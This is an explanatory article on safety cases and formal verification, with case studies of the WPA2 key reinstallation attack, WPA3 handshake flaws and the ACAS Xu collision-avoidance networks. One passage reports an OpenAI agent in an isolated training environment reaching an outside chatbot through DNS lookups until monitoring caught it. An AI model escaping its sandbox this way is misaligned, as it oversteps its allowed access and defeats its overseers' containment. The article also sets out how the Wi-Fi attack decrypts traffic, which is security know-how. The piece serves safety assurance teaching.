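# When verified properties are true but irrelevant to the hazard in AI safety cases

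## Safety cases, hazards and what a proof can establish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and independent assessors judge whether it is convincing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them, and developers of artificial intelligence have done so in the last few years.

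A safety case may include a mathematical proof as evidence. The proof can be correct, and the property it establishes can always hold, while the feared accident remains about as likely as before. How much the proof supports the safety case depends on the link between that property and the hazard.

### Hazards, claims and evidence

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. In his lectures *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) gives the example of a village whose only room for a football pitch is at the edge of a cliff. The hazard is the open edge, and the harm is a player falling over it. The villagers can eliminate the hazard (Rushby suggests bulldozing the cliff) or mitigate it, which means making it rarer or less serious, for example with a fence.

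*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of part that make up a safety case for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, for instance that a model cannot carry out some harmful task. Evidence is anything that establishes the facts, such as test results, data, simulations or proofs. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. If a model fails forty hacking exercises, the argument has to show why it would also fail against a real bank. That step can be wrong even when nobody disputes the test results.

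Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, wrote the top level of one safety case in logic so that a theorem prover (a program that checks deductions) could check it. The case claims that the system is safe on three grounds: the safety claim suits the system and its setting, a list contains all the relevant hazards, and the system handles every hazard on the list. Formal proof eliminates one of the three hazards. For the other two, the case relies on fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes and estimates how often it will occur. The prover needs only seconds to check the argument, but the list of hazards is an axiom, which human reviewers supply by declaring the hazard analysis good enough. Rushby considers identifying hazards among the most delicate and important judgements in a safety case.

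### Who uses safety cases for AI

The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm (an inability argument).

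OpenAI followed with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power. 卜 describes the review procedure in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, the training team answers it, and then senior leaders review the case, each with a veto.

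OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, covers a model's path from research through use by staff to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short.

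AI safety cases have less to work with than those in older fields. An aircraft control system has a written design, and engineers know how it usually fails. Nobody writes a large AI model line by line to a specification, as Lee and colleagues point out, and developers discover what it can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to rest on a developer finding no problems at release, whereas an aerospace case would draw on engineering decisions made throughout development. If an AI safety case does contain a precise, checkable property, somebody chose it, and the property that is easiest to state may not be the one that bears on the harm.

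### What formal verification adds

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of one, meets a written specification. The specification is the exact statement to be proved, such as "the door never unlocks without a valid code". Testing tries some of the situations a program can meet, while a proof covers every situation in the model. This is possible because a short formula can describe infinitely many states. For example, "x is less than y" describes (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and every other such pair. A verified property is any precise statement about a system, or a model of it, that someone has established by proof, exhaustive checking or systematic testing.

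Aviation shows why engineers want proofs. Rushby reconstructs the origin of the industry's best-known number, a maximum failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, spend about 10⁸ hours in the air. If no catastrophic failure should happen in that time, and each aircraft carries ten software systems that could cause one, then each system may fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Random testing can measure failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but would take 114,000 years to reach 10⁻⁹. Engineers therefore need other evidence that a system is that reliable, and a proof is one candidate.

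### From the specification to the requirement

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave devised a scheme that shows what a proof does not cover by separating three kinds of statement. The requirement, R, is the condition people want in the world, such as that no player goes over the cliff. The specification, S, describes what the machine or structure does. The environment assumptions, W, are statements about the world outside the system, which the safety argument needs but the proof does not establish.

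Verification shows that the program meets S. Safety needs R. To get from one to the other, somebody has to show that W and S together entail R, or in symbols

W, S ⊢ R

and this further piece of reasoning is the satisfaction argument. Rushby puts nearly the same thing in the form "assumptions + design => requirements". People tend to think of such a proof as absolute, he adds, but it leaves open whether these are the right assumptions and the right requirements, and whether the design on paper is really the whole design.

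Rushby asks whether the fence can resist a collision with n players of weight w at speed s, which values of those numbers are reasonable, and whether "resist" means always or only probably. These questions all concern strength. Suppose an engineer answers them and proves that every panel will hold against the eleven heaviest players in the district running at full speed. This property is S, and it is true. Now suppose, adding to Rushby's example, that the cliff edge is 100 metres long and the fence is 60. Getting from S to R requires assuming that players reach the edge only where the fence stands, which is false in a football match. Stronger panels would allow a stronger theorem but leave 40 metres of the edge open, and a proof checker would not detect the unfenced section.

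(A fence can also meet its strength specification and do harm by itself. Rushby's example is a supplier who builds it out of barbed wire.)

The crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993 is a real example of a false W. The aircraft's software let the main braking devices deploy only after sensors in the landing gear registered that the plane was on the ground. The rule is sensible because reverse thrust in mid-air is dangerous, but it assumes that a plane rolling down a runway will trip the sensors. Kelly's *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* separates the hazard, an airframe travelling at about 170 knots without braking, from the surrounding conditions, which were heavy rain, standing water on the runway, and a wind that had shifted from across the plane to behind it. The plane aquaplaned. By Kelly's approximate figures, it covered 950 metres of a 2,800-metre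 runway in the 12 seconds before it began to brake, and was still travelling at about 70 knots when it reached the end. A proof that the software followed its rule would have been correct but would not have helped prevent the crash.

Arguments that an AI system is contained also need a W, the assumptions about the world on which they depend. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in an isolated training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses. The environment could have passed a test that it blocked ordinary web connections, but the argument for isolation would also have needed the false assumption that a name lookup cannot carry a message out. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, which supports having more than one safeguard.

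The usual division of labour makes such gaps easy to miss. Safety analysis covers the whole system and produces requirements for the software. According to another set of slides by Rushby, the software then gets no safety analysis of its own, and programmers build it to meet those requirements. This works when the requirements are right, but if they are wrong, software that meets them perfectly can still be unsafe.

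### The arithmetic of relevance

How much does a proof reduce the risk? Let H be the occurrence of the hazard and Q the verified property. By the rule of total probability,

P(H) = P(H|Q) × P(Q) + P(H|not Q) × P(not Q)

where P(H|Q) is the probability of the hazard if the property holds, and P(H|not Q) its probability if the property fails. A proof acts on P(Q), which it raises to 1 or very near it. The second term then drops out and the remaining risk is P(H|Q).

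Here are two invented systems. In both, the engineers are 90 per cent sure of Q before they prove it.

| | Risk if Q holds | Risk if Q fails | Risk before the proof | Risk after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| System B | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01009 | 0.0001 |

Before the proof, the risk is 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0102 for system A and 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01009 for system B, or about one in a hundred for each. The proof removes 2 per cent of the risk in system A and 99 per cent in system B, although the two proofs might be equally long, difficult and correct.

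Subtract the risk after the proof from the risk before it, and the reduction comes to

P(not Q) × [P(H|not Q) − P(H|Q)]

The factor in front is how much people doubted Q. The bracket measures how much Q matters to the hazard, and is 0.002 in system A and 0.0999 in system B. When the bracket is close to zero, there is a relevance gap (a working label, not a standard term), meaning that the property is true but the hazard is about as likely as before.

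A proof of Q can achieve little even when Q is relevant to the hazard, because people may already have been rightly confident that Q holds. And even when the risk depends heavily on Q, proving Q may not make the system safe. If Q has a 10% chance of failing, and the risk is 0.02 if Q holds and 0.5 if it fails, the proof would cut the total risk from 0.068 to 0.02, which may still be far too high for an aircraft.

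The formula can also mislead because conditional probabilities reflect correlation, whatever its cause. Suppose Q mostly holds in systems from careful companies, and careful companies also avoid H by other means. Then P(H|not Q) will be well above P(H|Q) even if Q does nothing to prevent H, and a careless company that obtains the proof will not reduce its risk of H. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* addresses this with a rule that everything a safety argument cites should have a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard.

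The relevance gap cannot arise for one property, perfection. Perfect software never fails in operation, however long it runs. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) takes up the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood's idea that one can speak of the probability that a piece of software is perfect. If Q is perfection and H is software failure, P(H|Q) is zero by definition. The probability of failure is then the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. In the lectures, Rushby gives an example: if an assessor is 95 per cent confident that each of these two probabilities is below 10⁻³, the assessor can be 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶.

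Rushby notes that other properties "won't do". Even correctness is not enough if it means only agreement with a specification, because the specification may be flawed. He wants correctness with respect to the critical claims. For any weaker property, the term P(H|Q) × P(Q) stays in the sum, and its size depends on W and R, which the proof did not address.

Nobody should expect these numbers to be very precise. Rushby asks why an assessor should believe 10⁻⁴ and not 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, and says the field still has to develop a basis for such estimates. The formula is useful anyway, because anyone who uses it to present a proof must state how likely the harm would be if the property held.

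### Unsound proofs and false test results

A safety case can also fail because Q is false. The proof may be unsound because the prover has a bug or a mathematician skipped a case. A test may also give a false result. In an illustrative table by Rushby, an incorrect system passes its tests 5 per cent of the time if the test oracle (the means of judging whether an output is right) is correct, and 30 per cent of the time if the oracle is bad. In all these cases P(Q) is lower than the assessors believe, and they need better evidence for the same property. They can run the proof through an independent checker, or fix the oracle and test again. This extra work does not close a relevance gap, because it only confirms Q again.

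Unsound provers look like a smaller worry than incorrect or incomplete formalization. Rushby said in a 2010 talk that every verification system had had soundness bugs, but that nobody had exploited one to prove a false theorem. In his rough error budget, he allows 10⁻⁵ or less for the prover, around 10⁻⁴ for mistakes in the formal statements, and a similar figure for incompleteness, which is mostly the difference between the most detailed model and reality.

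Mistakes in the formal statements, which in his experience are the main source of error in formal verification, can directly produce a relevance gap. An engineer writes down something other than what they meant, and the proof of the written statement is sound. An extreme case is a vacuous proof, which succeeds because the situation it covers never arises in the model. Incompleteness can also produce a relevance gap. The theorem is true of the model, but applying it to the machine requires another environment assumption, that the machine behaves like the model. This assumption falls outside the verification boundary, the line between what a proof covers and what people trust without one.

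The requirements may also be wrong before anyone formalises them. Rushby thinks faulty requirements are the main source of errors in flight software, but he leaves them out of his estimate because they are not specific to formal verification. An assessor of a safety case has to account for this possibility, for example by recording it as a defeater. The review method Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters to record specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

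## The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure and then broken

WPA2, part of the IEEE 802.11 Wi-Fi standard, encrypts traffic between a router and the devices connected to it. In 2005 researchers proved that WPA2's opening exchange of messages, the four-way handshake, gives the two sides a secret key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could read the encrypted traffic anyway. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true.

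### How the handshake works

Before the handshake begins, the router and the client (the laptop or phone that wants to connect) already share a secret. On a home network this comes from the Wi-Fi password. Four messages then turn it into a new session key:

1. The router sends the client a random number.
2. The client picks a random number of its own and computes the session key from both numbers and the shared secret. It sends its number to the router with a check code made with the new key.
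3. The router computes the same session key and verifies the code. It then sends the client a group key, used for broadcasts to all devices, in encrypted form.
4. The client installs both keys and sends a confirmation. The router installs the session key when the confirmation arrives.

Computing a key and installing it are separate steps. A device that has computed the key but not installed it cannot yet use it to encrypt messages (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*).

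After the client installs the session key, it numbers each packet it sends, going up by one each time. A cipher mixes the key with the packet number to produce a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, which the client combines with the message. Because the number changes, every packet gets a different keystream. Installing a key resets the packet number to its starting value. This is harmless with a new key, because the client has not used any of that key's keystreams yet.

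### What the proofs covered

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) uses a formal logic for reasoning about protocols to analyse the handshake, which the 802.11i amendment added to the standard. It gives a separate proof for each part of the protocol and then shows that the parts fit together. The slides *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (Sundararajan, He and colleagues, 2008) put the results in ordinary words: only authorised devices join the network, devices do not join a rogue network, the device at the other end is really present, and the keys are fresh and secret. Their theorem is that the protocol satisfies the properties listed in the standard.

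WPA2's main cipher had its own security proof. Green's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) points out that such proofs guarantee security only if no packet number ever repeats under the same key. The handshake proof did not establish that this condition held.

### The reinstalled key

Radio messages get lost, so the protocol has the router resend message 3 if it does not receive the confirmation in message 4. A client that receives message 3 a second time reinstalls the same key and resets its packet number to the starting value.

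An attacker can cause this by setting up a copy of the router on another radio channel, getting the client to connect to the copy, and relaying messages between the client and the real router. The attacker relays messages 1 to 3 unchanged but holds back message 4. By then the client has completed its side of the handshake and begun sending encrypted data. Because the router hasn't received message 4, it resends message 3. The attacker relays it, the client reinstalls the key, and its next packets reuse earlier keystreams.

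To see why this exposes the content, take two messages P1 and P2 encrypted with the same keystream K. The ciphers that WPA2 uses for data combine message and keystream by XOR, as Vanhoef and Piessens note in *Release the Kraken* (2018). XOR (written ⊕) compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The attacker picks up two encrypted messages:

C1 = P1 ⊕ K

C2 = P2 ⊕ K

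XORing anything with itself gives zeros, so when the attacker combines the two, the keystream cancels:

C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ K ⊕ P2 ⊕ K = P1 ⊕ P2

Suppose the first message is the letter H, 01001000 in the usual computer code, the second is N, 01001110, and the keystream for both is 10110101. The encrypted letters are 11111101 and 11111011, and their XOR is 00000110. If the attacker can guess that the first message was H, XORing H with 00000110 gives 01001110, which is N. The attacker has read the second letter without knowing the key or the password. Much network traffic is predictable enough to guess. Even without knowing either message, an attacker can often work out both from their XOR if both are in ordinary English.

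With every WPA2 cipher, the attacker can decrypt packets from the client and replay old packets to it. With two of the three ciphers, the attacker can also forge packets. HTTPS adds a second layer of encryption to web pages, which the attack does not remove by itself. Vanhoef (2017), in his conference slides *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, reports that the attack on the four-way handshake did not work on Windows and iOS because those systems rejected the repeated message 3, although the standard's description of the client allows it to accept one.

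Linux and Android 6 fared worst because their Wi-Fi software erased the session key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested. When message 3 arrived again, the software installed the all-zero key left in memory. The negotiated key was still secret, as the theorem guaranteed, but the client was now encrypting with a key that anybody could guess.

When Vanhoef and Piessens published the flaw, they noted that their attacks violate none of the properties proved in the formal analyses. The session key stays private, and the handshake still confirms the identity of the client and the router.

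### Testing the standard's list of properties

That left open whether the standard's full list of security properties would have excluded the attack if somebody had checked it against a more realistic model. Singh, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties*, set out to answer this. They used Tamarin, a program that takes a description of a protocol and a property written in logic. It assumes an attacker who controls the whole network, and searches for either a proof of the property or a sequence of steps that breaks it. (On hard problems it may find neither.)

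The researchers first built models of the handshake that were vulnerable to known attacks, including key reinstallation. They then wrote down the security properties that the standard requires of the handshake and used Tamarin to check the models against them. The models vulnerable to key reinstallation satisfied every property, which showed that the properties were not enough to rule out the attack. A device could therefore meet all of the standard's stated security goals and still leak its users' traffic.

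They then proposed an additional property. The vulnerable models violated it, and enforcing it stopped the attack. To prevent the attack, such a property has to rule out either the second installation of a key or the reset that follows.

The method is limited because it starts from an attack somebody has already found. It can show that a list of properties is too short and whether a proposed addition covers the known attack, but a list that passes may still miss an attack nobody has thought of.

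### Where the fault lay

Galois, a formal verification company, argued in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the 2005 proof was not wrong, because it did not cover the behaviour in which the flaw appears. Galois blamed the way researchers present such work. In its account, they know exactly what they have proved, but they fear that others will find it dull, so they write "we have proved this protocol secure" in the abstract. The title of the 2008 slides makes the same kind of claim, although the theorem in them is narrower.

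Cremers and colleagues criticize the model behind the proof more harshly. They find three simplifications, each of which was enough to hide the attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It included only one of the protocol's counters, the one for the group key, and assumed that this counter always increases, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. It also treated each protocol as a single run from start to finish, without the repeats and loops that let a counter go back. These findings undercut Galois's remark that, as far as anyone knew, the models matched the specification.

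However, a more faithful model would not have been enough. The models Singh and colleagues built contained the flaw and still passed every test on the standard's list. The secrecy theorem was sound and worth having, since a protocol that leaked its keys would be useless. But the properties people chose to prove did not ensure that outsiders could not read the traffic.

The handshake and the cipher had each been proved secure, but as Vanhoef wrote on one of his slides, "The combination was not proven secure!" The cipher's proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat under one key, and the handshake controlled when those numbers were reset. In the W, S, R scheme, the cipher's proof relied on an environment assumption that the handshake could violate.

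Researchers can still prove the parts of a protocol separately, as long as somebody checks that each part provides what the others assume. Green thought nobody had done this because the number of cases grows exponentially as parts are added. A reader commented on his post that the number of cases does not grow this way, and that the bug would have been found if the standards body had required a combined proof before approving the protocol. Cremers and colleagues later needed about 12 person-months to build their combined model, and spent much of that time understanding the standard. Although this is a lot of work for one research group, it is little for a protocol used by most of the world's Wi-Fi devices.

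### Proving the repaired protocol

The first repairs failed because they addressed the known attack too narrowly. Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed that a client should never reset the packet number of a key that is currently installed, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different rule. In *Release the Kraken*, they bypassed both rules for the group key. A client that wakes from Wi-Fi's power-saving sleep mode receives the current group key from the router. The attacker delays one of these messages, lets the client install a newer group key, and then delivers the delayed message with the older key. The client obeys the rules because it has not reinstalled the key it was using, but it now has an old key installed, so the attacker can replay old broadcasts.

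Cremers and colleagues therefore modelled the mechanisms together. Their Tamarin model has seven types of state machine, which cover the four-way handshake, group key distribution, sleep mode and message encryption. In the model, devices can run any number of sessions at once.

Cremers and colleagues also gave the attacker a new power. Proofs of this kind usually assume perfect encryption, which nobody can break without the key. In the new model, an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number immediately learns the key. This is harsher than reality, where key reinstallation exposes messages and leaves the session key secret. But it means that a protocol with the flaw now fails an old property, secrecy of the session key. Singh and colleagues had instead exposed the flaw by adding a property. An advantage of the stronger attacker is that the rule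 applies to every key in the protocol, including keys whose reuse nobody thought to forbid.

Without the repairs, the model reproduced the key reinstallation attacks, which shows that it was detailed enough to find them. With the repairs in place, the researchers proved that the shared secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret, and that each completed handshake on one side matches exactly one on the other. The proof has about 70 intermediate and final results, and Tamarin takes around two hours to check it. Nearly all of that time is spent on two intermediate results showing that neither the client nor the router ever reuses a packet number when encrypting, which earlier proofs had left out.

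Even this proof leaves a small gap of the same kind. An attacker who gets a client to reinstall a group key can replay broadcasts to that client, and Cremers and colleagues say this would violate none of the properties they proved. They neither found such an attack on the repaired protocol nor proved it impossible. The proof also concerns the design, so it does not rule out faults in particular products. In one such fault, called Kr00k, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after the client had disconnected, which the standard does not allow.

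### The analysis of WPA3

WPA3, introduced in 2018, adds a new password exchange called SAE (Simultaneous Authentication of Equals). With WPA2, an attacker can record a connection and then try out passwords offline. SAE prevents this, and it does not reinstall keys. *What a Mesh* (Metere, Lilli and colleagues, 2026) analyses SAE at two levels because the standard describes it twice, once as an exchange of messages between two parties and once as a state machine inside a single device.

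At the message level, they found that an attacker could block a device's messages to its partner and send them back to the device, which would accept them as proof that it was talking to somebody who knew the password. A device can prevent this by rejecting an opening message identical to its own. Researchers had known of the attack since at least 2015, and the description of the state machine included a faulty version of this check. But that description is an optional example, so programmers who worked from the main text could miss the check. An analysis of the state machine alone would also have missed the attack, because the attack breaks none of the properties that people usually check at that level.

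The standard allows a device only one unfinished exchange with any given partner. Metere and colleagues checked this property and found no violation. The standard does not require that an exchange always be able to end, so they added that requirement, and it failed. A faulty opening message could leave an exchange stuck, with the timer that should have cleared it switched off. The verified property makes this worse, because the device cannot start another exchange with that partner, and the partner is locked out of the network. An attacker could cause this deliberately. Adding two transitions to the state machine that delete the stuck exchange fixes the problem.

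The researchers reported more than 20 faults in the specification, and the IEEE working group accepted 19 of their 25 proposed changes. The group acknowledged that the other six addressed real issues but considered those issues too unlikely to justify rewriting the standard. The analysis covers only SAE, which supplies the shared secret, and not the four-way handshake that WPA3 devices still use afterward to produce the session key.

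## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks verified one decision at a time

The Wi-Fi proofs covered parts of a protocol but not how those parts behaved together. Proofs about neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance similarly checked single decisions without checking what happened over a series of them. In 2017, researchers proved that the networks give sensible advice in certain situations. In 2022, two other researchers showed that an aircraft could follow the advice exactly, with perfect sensors, and still have a near collision.

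### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

A collision-avoidance system is the last safeguard when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The newest family of these systems, ACAS X, relies on a large table, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). For each situation, the table lists a score for every available manoeuvre, and the system chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Its designers compute the scores in advance, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot.

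ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. An early table for its horizontal turns filled hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but older aircraft computers needed it to be below about 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table.

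The compressed system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

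A single large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Those two inputs determine which network is used, and that network takes the other five inputs. In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. They cautioned that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

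The 45 networks are a research benchmark. The ACAS X logic that regulators have accepted uses a numeric table, and the failures described below do not show that any system in service has the same faults.

### Ten properties of single outputs

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a program for proving properties of such networks and tested it on all 45. Each network contains 300 simple units. A unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once every unit is fixed as "on" or "off", the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Reluplex fixes a unit's state only when it has to, and in these tests it never came close to having to fix all 300.

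The program searches for an input that violates a property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. The researchers checked ten properties. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score in these networks.

| | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
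| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 tried |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 tried |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held on the 1 tried |
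| 6 | If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Held on the 1 tried |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 tried |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is that or "clear of conflict" | Failed on the 1 tried |
| 9 | A nearby intruder changes a previous "weak right" to "strong left" | Held on the 1 tried |
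| 10 | For a far-away intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Held on the 1 tried |

The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property did not allow for this. The failure of property 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table on an input, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

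### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 looks like a safety requirement, because it makes the network advise a turn when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft. Its formal version, however, covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft itself flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second at least, so the time until they are within 500 feet of each other is at most

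(1,800 − 500) / 1,940 ≈ 0.67 seconds.

In that time the strongest turn moves the aircraft about 12 feet sideways. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, there will be a near collision whichever advisory the network gives. The property is true on all 42 networks, but it makes no difference to the hazard in such an encounter.

A turn has to come earlier to be useful, and its effect depends on the advisories that follow. The system issues a new advisory every second. Each one changes the aircraft's heading, which changes the next inputs, and also determines which network runs next. A property of a single output therefore doesn't establish where the aircraft will be after a minute of advisories. Ruling out a collision requires a closed-loop property, which describes a controller acting repeatedly on the physical system. *Reluplex* leaves this for later work, remarking that it would be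 interesting to verify that following the advisories does avoid collisions.

### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether, in closed loop, following the networks' advisories can lead to a near mid-air collision when two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet when no time remains before the loss of vertical separation.

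They assumed that both aircraft keep a constant speed, that the intruder flies straight, that the other aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and that the sensors make no errors. These assumptions all favour the system, so a collision under them is strong evidence against the networks. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would not cover slow pilots, noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

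Following every possible encounter forwards from its start would take a vast amount of computing. Bak and Tran worked backwards instead:

1. They added a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they go into a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so one can simply run the network on each of them.
2. They divided all the near-collision states into cells. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this made 1,267,200 cells.
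3. For each cell and the advisory that led into it, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks there and kept only the states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the rounded system could not reach the cell. If the trail led back beyond 60,760 feet, they had found a path to a near collision.
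5. They replayed the start of that path on the original networks, without rounding. If the near collision did not recur, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Bak and Tran proved that, as the grid gets finer, the method eventually either proves some rounded version of the system safe or finds a near collision in the original. But the original networks may be unsafe even if a rounded version is safe.

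### The tail chase and other counterexamples

The attempt to prove safety over the full range of speeds failed. The search usually found a near collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran thought a longer range might fix this.

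The tail chase is more worrying. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots), while the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (about 68 knots) and is already moving away from the intruder's path. For the first seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". The networks then advise right turns that bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart. The published starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned.

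None of the ten properties covers any moment of this encounter. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more. Property 5 applies only to much slower intruders, property 6 only to intruders on a nearly opposite heading, and the other four only to networks that are not used in level flight. Reluplex could have proved all ten properties on every network without ruling out this near collision.

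The case also shows a weakness in the usual statistical measure, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well while causing some near collisions itself, as long as it prevents more than it causes. That comparison may be right for estimating overall risk, but it does not support a claim that the system never creates a conflict.

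Because many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof then succeeded, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It applies to the rounded system, so an aircraft would need the rounding step on board for the proof to cover it. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

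Lowering the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second made the rounded system unsafe, and a finer grid then revealed a near collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. This near collision occurred only when the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. The failure was narrow, with a final distance of 498.5 feet, but it occurred just below the speeds for which the proof had succeeded.

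A near collision also occurred in a case with a slow intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At the moment of the switch, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and the input for its direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, although the real direction had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

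### What random simulation missed

Ordinary testing could have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated random encounters, with no sensor noise. In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 unsafe paths on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters, so a single batch would usually have contained none. Unsafe paths were rarer in this case because a random start must also have the right vertical timing to produce one.

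The simulations were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. Across 150 million simulated level encounters, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second on an unsafe path, but the backward search found an unsafe path at 882. With changing altitude, the highest speed on an unsafe path was 343 feet per second in the simulations and 964.1 in the backward search. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would solve the problem.

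These rates come from starts spread evenly over the whole operating range, so they do not estimate how often real aircraft would come close to colliding. The simulations by Julian and colleagues are better for that because they used more realistic encounters. In those simulations, the networks were about as safe as the table on average, which is compatible with the tail chase existing.

### Closed-loop verification since 2022

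Checking single outputs has become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the ten ACAS Xu properties, alongside tests of image classifiers, and allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

Closed-loop verification is harder. Most tools compute a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. To keep the computation manageable, they use simple shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess can build up until the region overlaps with unsafe states that the system never reaches. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward calculation with a backward one and performs better than earlier methods, but acknowledges that even the forward calculation is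 difficult for nonlinear systems.

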